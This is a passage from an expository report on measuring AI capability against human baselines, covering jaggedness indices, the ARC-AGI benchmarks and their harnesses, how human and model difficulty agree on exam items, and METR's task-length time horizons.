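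But a baseline doesn't need to be repeated for every model, because people's abilities change much more slowly than models' do. SecureBio's original baseline has been compared with many models. At 15 to 30 minutes per question, one expert answer to each of the VCT's 322 questions takes 80 to 161 hours, or at most about a month of one specialist's working time. Even several answers per question would cost very little compared with developing a frontier model.

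Romero and colleagues point out that a baseline loses much of its use when researchers revise a benchmark or replace it with a harder one, and the VCT has already gone from 322 questions to 279. They propose using a language model to estimate, from a smaller group's scores, how the world's population would do on each question. This would reduce the need to recruit people, but the human baseline would then depend partly on a model's estimates.

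Developers could also start with a small group of experts and recruit more only if the result is close. A larger sample is unlikely to change the conclusion when a model leads virologists by 30 points, but it might well do so when the gap is six points, as it was between experts and o1-preview on ProtocolQA. Reporting the baseline properly takes even less effort. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers, they found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria.

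The objection is much stronger when a threshold refers to very rare experts. If only a few hundred people in the world have the skill, a developer may be unable to recruit more than a handful, however much it pays. It could then report their results with a wide margin of error, or use STREAM's option of explaining why a human baseline is impractical and choosing another comparison. Neither approach would give it good grounds for saying that its model had been shown to be below the level of those experts.

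## Benchmark profiles: where models exceed experts and where they fall below ordinary people

A benchmark profile shows each of a model's abilities separately, including unevenness that an average over many tests can hide. The profile's shape depends on the model, which tests researchers use, and which people they compare the model with.

### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues start from the z-scores described earlier, which give the distance between a model and the human average in human standard deviations. Some of these distances are huge, because computers do a few things that people can hardly do at all. To keep one such task from dominating the profile, they clip every score at a limit C, for example 3:

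z′ = max(−C, min(C, z))

A model 40 standard deviations above people then counts as +3, roughly the level of the best person in a thousand. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores across the N tasks in the profile:

J = √[(1/N) × Σ(z′ᵢ − m)²]

Here m is the average of the clipped scores. A model has an index of 0 if it is equally far above people on every task or equally far below them on every task.

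With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +1.99 on AIME 2025 (mathematics) and −1.02 on ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles), so its J is 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored +2.29 and +0.47, which gives a J of 0.91. J fell because the puzzle score improved more than the mathematics score, and Morris and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that Gemini's abilities are becoming smoother.

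The mismatch between the two human baselines also affects the index. AIME entrants are school students who qualified by doing well in an earlier round. The puzzle average matches the result of a study of 1,729 people hired online, who averaged 64% according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. The table uses invented replacement baselines to show how the index would change if both groups were ordinary people, or if both were unusually good at the test.

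| Human baselines | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| Mathematics scores from the general public (average 1 point, standard deviation 1.5) | 2.01 | 1.26 |
| Puzzle scores from very strong solvers (average 95%, standard deviation 5 points) | 2.49 | 2.64 |

The trend reverses in the last row. Both models score so far below the strong solvers on the puzzles that clipping sets them both to −3, which hides the improvement from 41% to 75%. Only the gain in mathematics still counts, and it makes the newer model look more jagged.

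The index also depends on the mix of tests. If Gemini 2.5 Pro's profile contained nine mathematics tests at +1.99 and one puzzle test at −1.02, its index would be 0.90, about the same as its successor's, even though the model had not changed. Morris and colleagues discuss several lists of abilities that could determine the mix, from ten or twenty broad cognitive abilities to a European catalogue of some 14,000 occupational skills. They admit that a short list of practical skills may not be fully principled.

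The index also tends to fall as models approach the maximum score. Full marks on AIME are 15 points, which is 2.50 standard deviations above the entrants' average, and full marks on the puzzles are 1.57 standard deviations above the crowd-workers' average. A model with perfect scores on both would have an index of 0.47, however uneven its abilities were beyond what these tests can measure. Gemini 3 Pro already scored 14.25 on AIME, so even a large advance in mathematics could have raised its score by at most 0.75 points.

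### Grading models by human reference

A percentile avoids some of these difficulties because it depends only on what share of people a model outperforms. In 2023, a Google DeepMind team also led by Meredith Ringel Morris used percentiles in a scheme called Levels of AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means a system with the breadth of human abilities. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "Virtuoso" one reaches the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

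The scheme grades narrow systems separately. The team rated AlphaGo a Virtuoso at Go, but rated the ChatGPT of 2023 only Emerging as a general system. A general system has to reach a level on most cognitive tasks, so it can have a few weak spots and still qualify. In their 2026 paper, Morris and colleagues describe the level as the floor of a system's general capability, which leaves room for fewer weak spots. By their estimate, Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top 3% of people in mathematics and the bottom 16% at puzzles. Judged by its floor on these two tests, it would be below Competent, and its mathematics score would not raise its level.

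Showing that a model reaches a high percentile also requires many human test-takers. The Virology Capabilities Test had 68 virologists, too few to establish whether a model is better than 99% of all virologists. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* also ranks a system by the share of people it outperforms, across ten cognitive faculties. It calls for further scrutiny even if a system outperforms almost everyone in the sample on all ten, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

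*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Dawn Song and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores models out of a hundred, with ten points for each of ten abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading psychological account of how human mental abilities are organised. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories.

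The standard deviation of the ten scores rose from 2.7 points for GPT-4 to 3.1 for GPT-5, so GPT-5 was slightly more uneven as well as far more capable. This change is in the opposite direction from the Gemini example, although the measure differs from the jaggedness index because its points show progress towards a target rather than distance from the human average.

Weighting ten abilities equally is simple, but users do not divide their time equally among them. In the baseline case of the bridge model from *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, users face on average twice as much uncertainty as an equally weighted benchmark implies.

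A model's profile may also change with the test conditions. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) suggests repeating the ten-ability test under altered conditions and correlating the new scores with the old ones. A high correlation means that the model's relative strengths and weaknesses have stayed similar. But a model that lost 20 points on every ability would still have a perfect correlation, so the paper also compares the average scores. The recent history of the ARC-AGI puzzles shows that test conditions can matter a great deal.

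### ARC-AGI and the meaning of "easy for humans"

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The tasks require basic ideas such as objects and symmetry, but no learned knowledge. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), every version of the test is designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI".

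ARC-AGI-1 met that aim for five years. AI scores stayed below 20% until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs the tests, credits the breakthrough that followed to OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer. In March 2025 the foundation released ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but requires longer chains of reasoning. People needed about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 on ARC-AGI-1, and o3 scored 3%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*.

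The winning entry in the foundation's 2025 competition scored 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2. The 2026 winner scored 91.25%, less than two years after the benchmark's release, and three other teams passed 85%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the tasks. For ARC-AGI-2, this means that of the roughly nine or ten people who tried each task, at least two solved it within two attempts. A typical person scores much lower. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) report in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that 62% of 13,405 recorded human attempts succeeded.

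Suppose that each person has only a 20% chance of solving a certain task. If ten people try it independently, the chance that at least two succeed is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ ≈ 62%

A task that four in five people fail would usually still count as "easy for humans" in ARC-AGI-2. A model that scored 75% on the benchmark would do much better than the average human attempt, yet could appear to be 25 points below people.

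ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small video games without instructions, so players must work out the controls, the rules and what counts as winning. The foundation had ten members of the public try each game, and kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten players finished one of the public games, but only six of twelve finished another. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, wrote that an average, untrained person could solve all the puzzles, but the selection rule shows only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game could finish it.

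The score measures how efficiently a model learns. If a is the number of actions a model takes to complete a level, and h is the median number among the people who completed it, the level score is:

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as h gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level contributes one fifteenth of the score and the last five fifteenths.

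People who give up on a level have no effect on h, so the human reference is the median successful player, not the median person. Someone who matches h on the first three levels of a five-level game and then gives up scores 40%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore far above ordinary human performance.

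### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.5%. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one of ARC Prize's two set-ups and 99.9% in the other.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% (launch set-up) | Not reported | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not reported | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* |
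| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported | Faisal |

A harness is the software that passes information between the game and the model. With the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July 2026 and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

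When OpenAI kept the reasoning from one move to the next and summarised long histories instead of cutting them off, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Provider Adapter harness gives Astra the same two features. With it, Astra scored 96.7% even at the setting for no extra reasoning, far above its best result with the standard harness. Memory apparently made a much bigger difference than extra reasoning.

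ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. This is a good reason to use the harness for ranking models but a weaker reason to use it for comparing models with people, because human players remember what they were thinking a move ago. An evaluator who wants to know what a determined user could achieve should also prefer the adapter, since OpenAI offers both settings to any developer.

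Some gains from a harness are less trustworthy than others because they may reflect preparation for particular games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that researchers at Duke University built while studying three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. OpenAI's settings are general product features, so the adapter results are less likely to reflect such preparation.

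Mixing the two harnesses exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large increase. Even 62.7% is probably higher than the average human tester would have scored, because OpenAI's estimate of 48% for that tester comes from the public games, and Astra played private ones that are harder for people as well.

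Astra also disproved ARC Prize's prediction that people would still need fewer actions than AI even after AI learned to finish the games. With the adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human reference on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed goals that leave out much of the real world's complexity. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

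### Whether profiles are getting smoother

Many well-known weaknesses have disappeared quickly. Margondai and colleagues presented ARC-AGI-2 as one of the more durable human advantages, but within the year the competition winner had scored 91.25%. Metz quotes the economist Alex Imas as saying "the valleys in the technology are closing".

AI has improved less at physical work. Margondai and colleagues cite Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, which found that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. The human score of 100% in their chart is an unmeasured assumption, based on people doing such tasks routinely. The later robot experiments with GPT-6 Astra, described above, suggest that the weakness has shrunk but not disappeared.

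A list of famous failures is unreliable evidence of the overall trend, because researchers found those failures by looking for them. Suppose a model fails 50 of 1,000 everyday tasks, and researchers publish 20 of those failures as a benchmark, on which the model scores 0%. If its developer then fixes 18 of the 20, the benchmark score rises to 90%, but the success rate on all 1,000 tasks rises only from 95% to 96.8%. The benchmark greatly exaggerates both the model's initial weakness and its later improvement.

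The ARC-AGI series is biased by design toward tasks that people do better than models. The ARC Prize Foundation describes its goal as measuring the "residual gap" between AI and human-level intelligence, and it writes a new version when models close the old gap. Each version therefore starts with models far behind people. Readers would conclude that AI was always bad at reasoning if they saw only the launch scores, or that every weakness soon disappears if they saw only the final ones.

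Publishing a weakness also changes what models learn. While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, the foundation noticed that the model used ARC's own numbering of colours, which the prompt had not mentioned, and concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. The foundation says developers could also generate millions of similar puzzles and train on the solutions. Some of Gemini's improvement on ARC-AGI-1, and therefore some of the fall in its jaggedness index, may come from familiarity with this kind of puzzle.

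Selection can inflate strengths in the same way. Margondai and colleagues describe a study of 304 published medical cases, chosen for their extreme diagnostic difficulty, in which an AI system diagnosed 80% to 85.5% correctly and 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists who could not use search engines or ask colleagues. The gap of at least 60 points is weak evidence of how the system would compare with a suitable specialist on an ordinary patient.

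The evidence so far doesn't show whether profiles are becoming smoother. The Gemini comparison uses only two tests, and the rise in unevenness from GPT-4 to GPT-5 comes from one pair of models that OpenAI has since replaced. The vision results described earlier show that Astra was very uneven, but they cover only one point in time. A better study would draw tasks at random from a fixed list of activities, before anyone knew which ones models failed. It would give the same tasks to one well-defined group of people and to several generations of models, and keep the tasks private so that developers could not train on them.

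Until someone runs such a study, a well-known weakness is a poor basis for judging a model safe, because changing the model's settings may remove it.

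## Item-level studies: whether tasks hard for people are hard for models

Several of the safety arguments above, including Anthropic's old shortcut for ruling out its research thresholds and the risk estimates of Murray and colleagues, rank tasks by difficulty and assume that a model will fail the harder ones first. Item-level studies compare how people and models do on each question, which tests whether this kind of assumption holds when tasks are ranked by how hard they are for people.

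Researchers often conflate three questions: whether models fail more often as questions get harder for people, whether there is a level of difficulty below which models never fail, and whether models can judge what people find hard. Evidence on one of these is of little use in answering the others.

### Better on hard questions, still unreliable on easy ones

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 language models from 2020 to 2023 on additions, anagrams, geography, science questions and text editing. They mostly estimated how hard people would find an item from a simple property, such as the number of carrying operations in an addition or the number of letters in an anagram. They then surveyed people to convert these properties to a scale from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail. Turning "efe"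 into a word scores 18, and adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35. The scale reflects people's expectations, so actual failure rates may differ.

All the models did worse as difficulty rose, and the correlation between difficulty and performance was high except for one family of models on addition. Yet the models also failed very simple items. No model in Meta's LLaMA family got 60% of the easiest items right. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on items of medium and high difficulty, and it came close to having no failures only on easy science questions. Zhou and colleagues point out that someone who has seen a model add 50-digit numbers will probably trust it to add 3,913 and 92. Later models also declined fewer questions and gave more wrong answers that sounded sensible.

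All these models are now old. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures by newer models, such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in an online document. Because these examples were hand-picked, they show that such failures still happened, but not how often.

### How closely the two kinds of difficulty agree

More recent studies have better data on people. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on over 4,000 questions from four exams, using questions whose difficulty was known from real test-takers. More than 300 students had tried each of the medical questions, for example. Li and colleagues used item response theory to estimate how hard each question was for the models as a group. They then compared the difficulty rankings for models and people using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical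 and 0 if they are unrelated.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used competition mathematics problems with difficulty scores from secondary school students. They trained a probe, a simple statistical predictor, to estimate a model's chance of success from its internal activity just before it starts to answer. For GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning, the correlation between the probe's predictions and student difficulty fell as the model reasoned longer. The predictions also became less accurate, which may account for part of the fall. Their correlation with the model's actual success rate dropped from 0.58 to 0.40.

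*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) tested models on 58 *New York Times* Spelling Bee puzzles, in which players make as many words as they can from seven letters. It compared the models' results with the share of people who found each word, based on 10,000 people per puzzle. Models were more likely to miss words that people often missed, but they also missed some that nearly everyone found.

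Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, combined 890 published results on how well language models mark children's short answers. He found no relationship between how closely human markers agreed on a question and how closely models agreed with the humans. But all 890 results concern the same ten questions, so his estimate doesn't rule out a moderate relationship in either direction. Disagreement between markers may also reflect a vague marking scheme more than a difficult task.

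| Study | Task | Source of human difficulty | Relationship with model difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | US medical licensing exam | Test-takers' results | 0.13 |
| Li and colleagues | Cambridge English reading exam | Test-takers' results | 0.31 |
| Li and colleagues | SAT reading and writing | Test-takers' results | 0.30 |
| Li and colleagues | SAT mathematics | Test-takers' results | 0.39 |
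| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Competition mathematics | Students' results | About 0.65 with little reasoning, 0.45 with much (predicted by the probe) |
| Tuck and Verma | Spelling Bee words | Solvers' success rates | 0.28 to 0.42, depending on the model |
| Hardy | Marking short answers | Agreement between human markers | 0.00, with an interval from −0.27 to 0.28 (a regression coefficient) |

The link between human and model difficulty is similarly weak on other benchmarks. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found little or no positive correlation on most of its datasets, and mostly zero or negative correlations on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On the Arabic language questions in *AraLingBench* (2025), the median model scored 58% on questions annotators labelled easy, 50% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. The leading models followed the expected pattern more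 closely, scoring 76% on easy questions and 69% on hard ones.

Difficulty may correlate more strongly between models than between models and people. Tuck and Verma report an average correlation of 0.457 between models, higher than any model's correlation with human solvers. But they calculated the correlation between models from scores on whole puzzles, and the correlation with humans from single words. Averaging over a puzzle removes much of the noise, which tends to raise a correlation, so the comparison is only suggestive.

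### Why a narrow range of questions lowers the correlation

The high correlations in the 2024 study and the low ones since then do not necessarily conflict, because a correlation depends on how widely the questions vary in difficulty. Zhou and colleagues used addition problems with numbers of one to 100 digits, and almost any person or model that can add will do better on the short ones. A medical licensing exam contains only questions that medical students might reasonably be asked, so its questions differ much less in difficulty and other influences matter more.

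If r is the correlation over the full range of tasks, and u is the standard deviation of human difficulty in the selected tasks divided by that in the full range, the correlation in the selection is approximately:

r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Suppose that human and model difficulty correlate at 0.8 across all clock repairs, from changing a battery to rebuilding an astronomical clock. If an exam includes only repairs from the middle of the range, with a third of the original spread (u = 1/3), the correlation falls to 0.41 even though the model is the same.

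High scores have a similar effect. On the medical exam, at least 90% of the models correctly answered each of 75.6% of the questions, and the same was true of 70.4% of the questions in the hardest third for students. Questions that nearly every model gets right differ little in how hard they are for models, which leaves little variation to correlate with how hard they are for students. Li and colleagues recognise that this helps explain the correlation of 0.13. It could also explain some of the decline that Lugoloobi and colleagues observed, since longer reasoning raises success rates.

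But a narrow range cannot explain all of the disagreement. Human success on the Spelling Bee words ran from 3% to 97%, and the best models found only about two thirds of the words, yet no correlation exceeded 0.42. Some of the remaining disagreement is probably noise, because one run of a model gives only a hit or a miss for each word. The rest seems to be a real difference in what people and models find hard.

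### What a correlation of 0.4 allows

A correlation of 0.4 makes human difficulty useful for predicting a model's average failure rate on groups of tasks. Suppose the clock authority has 1,000 repair tasks, and the model fails the 200 it finds hardest. If human and model difficulty both follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.4, the model would fail about 44 of the 100 tasks that clockmakers find hardest, but only about 5 of the 100 they find easiest. The clockmakers' ranking is therefore a good place to start when predicting where the model will make most of its mistakes.

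For a pair of tasks the ranking is much less helpful. The chance that the task people find harder is also the harder one for the model is:

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

With r = 0.4 this is 63%, when tossing a coin would give 50%.

The authority would also be wrong to treat the easy tasks as safe to delegate, since the model fails one in twenty of them, or to assume the model can't do the hard tasks, since it completes 56 of the hardest 100. For a safety threshold, underestimating the model on hard tasks is usually the worse mistake, because it can hide a dangerous ability.

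On the Dutch puzzles in *The Shared Word*, Aya Expanse 32B, one of the smaller models tested, did better on puzzles that were easier for people. It solved 17.8% of the puzzles on which all three human judgments were wrong, and its score rose steadily to 46.8% on those where all three were right. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved most puzzles even in the group hardest for people. The researchers inspected that group by hand and found no single reason for the model's success.

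### Whether any questions are safe

Even a perfect correlation between difficulty and failure would not show that a model is reliable on easy questions. A model that solves 60% of the easiest questions and steadily fewer of the harder ones has a rank correlation of 1 between difficulty and failure rate, but it is unreliable at every level of difficulty. The correlation can't be calculated at all for a model that solves every question, because its failure rate doesn't vary.

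Recent reasoning models seem to have eliminated most failures on easy written exam questions. In the study by Li and colleagues, between 0% and 1.3% of questions, depending on the exam, were easy for students but failed by most models. This measure leaves out questions that one strong model fails and the others pass, so it cannot show that any particular model is reliable. GPT-5 scored between 92.4% and 97.6% on the four exams, so it had few failures of any kind. On the easiest Dutch puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.3%, or about 16 failures in 342 attempts. Another person might do no better, since the researchers put a puzzle in this group only if all three human judgments on it were correct.

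Other tasks still show large gaps. In the Spelling Bee, 91% of people found "data", but the models missed it in 94% of attempts. The relatively weak Qwen3 family made up 30 of the 39 model set-ups, but the other models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, also usually missed the word. It appeared in five puzzles, so there were 195 attempts and only about 12 successes. Even if those two models produced all 12, they missed the word in at least 73% of their 45 attempts. People could consult hints that the models did not get, and a model that could run a short program over a dictionary would find "data" at once.

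Neither of those two was a leading model. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on common-sense questions with a trap, such as a missing prerequisite (someone who walks to the car wash arrives without the car). Unnatural wording doesn't seem to be why the traps work, because how natural a question sounded barely correlated with how hard it was for models (−0.06). On the visual exam for active observers described earlier, the best model in July 2026 was still far behind people. So the progress on written questions doesn't extend to everything people find easy.

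Proving that a region is free of failures would take far more testing than these studies did. If a model makes no mistakes in n independent attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A perfect score on 57 puzzles would be compatible with a failure rate of 5%. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, an evaluator would need about 30,000 attempts without a mistake, on tasks representative of the model's actual use.

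### Whether models can judge what people find hard

A model may solve a question easily without recognising that people struggle with it. Li and colleagues showed models each question with its correct answer and asked them to estimate its difficulty for students. Over four exams, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.28 with the real difficulty. The correlation was 0.34 for GPT-5, lower than the 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. Models' actual failures also had an average correlation of 0.28 with human difficulty. Li and colleagues write that the failures match human difficulty even less well than the estimates do, which is true of the better estimators but not of the average.

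Stronger models tend to underestimate the difficulty. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) asked models to label reading and writing questions as easy, medium or hard. GPT-5.4 labelled 57% of the hard questions and 92% of the medium ones as easy. The two studies share several authors and apparently much of their material, so neither independently confirms the other.

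The order of difficulty implied by GPT-5's labels was less distorted than the labels themselves. Although GPT-5 labelled no items hard, its labels had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the true levels, close to GPT-4.1's 0.50 under the same conditions. When Wang and colleagues told GPT-5 to respond as a weak student, its agreement with the true levels rose from 0.14 to 0.43, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Few other models gained as much from this instruction.

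Models trained on human results predict how hard questions are for people better than models that are simply asked. ConvBERT, a small language model that Wang and colleagues trained on about 1,000 labelled questions, reached an agreement of 0.63, slightly above the best large model's 0.58. The probes that Lugoloobi and colleagues trained on students' results predicted the difficulty of new mathematics problems with a correlation of 0.83 to 0.87. A predictor that used only word frequencies reached at least 0.72, so much of the information about difficulty is in the wording of the problems.

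This matters for the methods of Murray and colleagues and of Romero and colleagues, described earlier, which use a language model to rank tasks by difficulty or to estimate human scores. Before relying on either estimate, an evaluator should check it against people's results on a sample of the same tasks, including some that the model solves easily.

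## Task-length studies: difficulty measured in human working time

Working time is another measure of how hard people find a task, and it covers a much wider range of difficulty than one exam does. A programmer can pick a shell script out of four file names in three seconds but may need eight hours to speed up a trading program. METR ranks such tasks by how long they take people, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate.

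The method assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) mentions exceptions, such as simple spatial reasoning and work that AI does quickly but that would take people extremely long. On METR's own tasks, human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' average success rate, partly because task lengths ranged widely, from one second to 30 hours.

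### From timed tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes how METR measures task difficulty in human working time. METR collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a program that scores attempts. It has since expanded the collection to 228.

METR hired skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and timed their work. These professionals had about five years of relevant experience on average, and could earn bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. METR's own employees did the shortest tasks, using a web app that could time answers that took only a second or two.

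For each task, METR discards the failed human attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people finish in one hour and four hours, the task's length is √(1 × 4), or two hours. If there is no usable human time, a researcher or outside expert estimates the length. People had eight hours for each of seven machine learning tasks, so METR instead set the length of those tasks at eight hours and counts a model as successful if it matches the average score people reached in about that time.

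The model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is how long the task takes people, and h is the model's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The term log₂(h / t) is the number of doublings from t to h, and β is how steeply success falls each time task length doubles. This is the item response formula described earlier, with human time in place of an estimated difficulty. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% success rate.

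### What the curve implies about one-minute tasks

On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two values determine the whole curve. They are log₂(289 / 27), or 3.42, doublings apart. At 80% the odds of success are 4 to 1, so:

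β = ln 4 / 3.42 ≈ 0.41

Each doubling of task length therefore multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.5. The average slope in METR's original study was roughly 0.6, or a factor of 1.8 per doubling, so the curve for Opus 4.5 is shallow. It gives these predictions:

| Task length for people | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96.5% |
| 10 minutes | 88% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
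| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 20 hours | 30% |

A model that completes half of all five-hour tasks would thus fail about one in 28 of those that take a person a minute.

The evidence for that last figure is weak, because it comes mainly from the shape of the curve. METR has also tried other shapes, including Weibull and Cauchy curves. Drawn through the same two points, these predict failure rates on one-minute tasks of 4.5% and 9.4%, respectively. Few of METR's tasks are near that length, since the shortest set stops at 30 seconds and the next is mostly tasks longer than four minutes. In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting method that had made every curve slightly too shallow.

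In a post on the limits of the method, one of the original researchers writes that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them (METR, 2026). If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero.

However, models do fail some very easy tasks, and those failures can raise the headline 50% horizon. In a note on its statistical assumptions, METR (2026) changed every Claude Opus 4.6 failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the easy failures, the fitted curve was steeper and fell to 50% at a shorter task length. Unreliability on easy work can therefore make a model with a jagged profile look capable of longer work than it is.

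A horizon also does not show how much a model's success varies among tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker whose project depends on a task like those in the first group would therefore see a success rate close to 100%, but retrying would not help with a task like those in the second.

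### Whose hours they are

A task's length depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues took five problems from METR's software and compared outside contractors with the employees who maintain the code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. For example, a maintainer dealt with one error message in 5 minutes, while a contractor took 81. The AI systems' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. Five problems are a very small sample, but the difference is large. METR accordingly recommends treating a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

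If every recorded time is five times too long for the people a threshold is about, every horizon is also five times too long. In doublings, that is:

log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3

In its January update, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. If a doubling takes about four months, a fivefold error corresponds to about nine months of progress, and an 18-fold error to about 17 months. A model would therefore reach an eight-hour threshold about nine months earlier if the hours were based on a contractor's speed than if they were based on someone five times as fast. Anthropic's former checkpoint of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours had this ambiguity unless it specified how well the expert knew the code.

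If every task length were wrong by the same proportion, the growth rate would not change, but errors in the long tasks alone would change it. The lengths of the long tasks are also the least certain. The collection has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only five of them. METR believes that 80% of its estimated lengths are within a factor of four of the true value. Some of the longest tasks probably rank as the longest because their estimates are too high, which would exaggerate the horizons of the best models. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that a consistent error in the long tasks could also distort the apparent acceleration of progress in 2025.

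Discarding failed attempts has the opposite effect. Suppose four clockmakers attempt a repair. Two finish, in four and six hours, and two give up after eight, though they would have needed 16 each. The geometric mean of the successful times is 4.9 hours, but if everyone had finished it would have been 8.9. Kwa and colleagues expect this to make the longer tasks look too short, because fewer than half of the human attempts on many of them succeeded. That would make models look less capable than they are. The researchers discarded the failures because many seemed to happen for reasons irrelevant to AI. The payment scheme, for example, encouraged people to give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

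When Kwa and colleagues calculated a horizon for the human participants in the same way as for the models, it came to about 1.5 hours, which they consider artificially low because METR had paid for up to eight hours per task. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing a model's reliability with people's at each task length, instead of with a fixed 50%. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, by the same author, warns against reading much into that number. With the model's results unchanged, the horizon would fall to 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people could do about twice as well as METR's contractors on the longest tasks.

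### Whether longer tasks are harder

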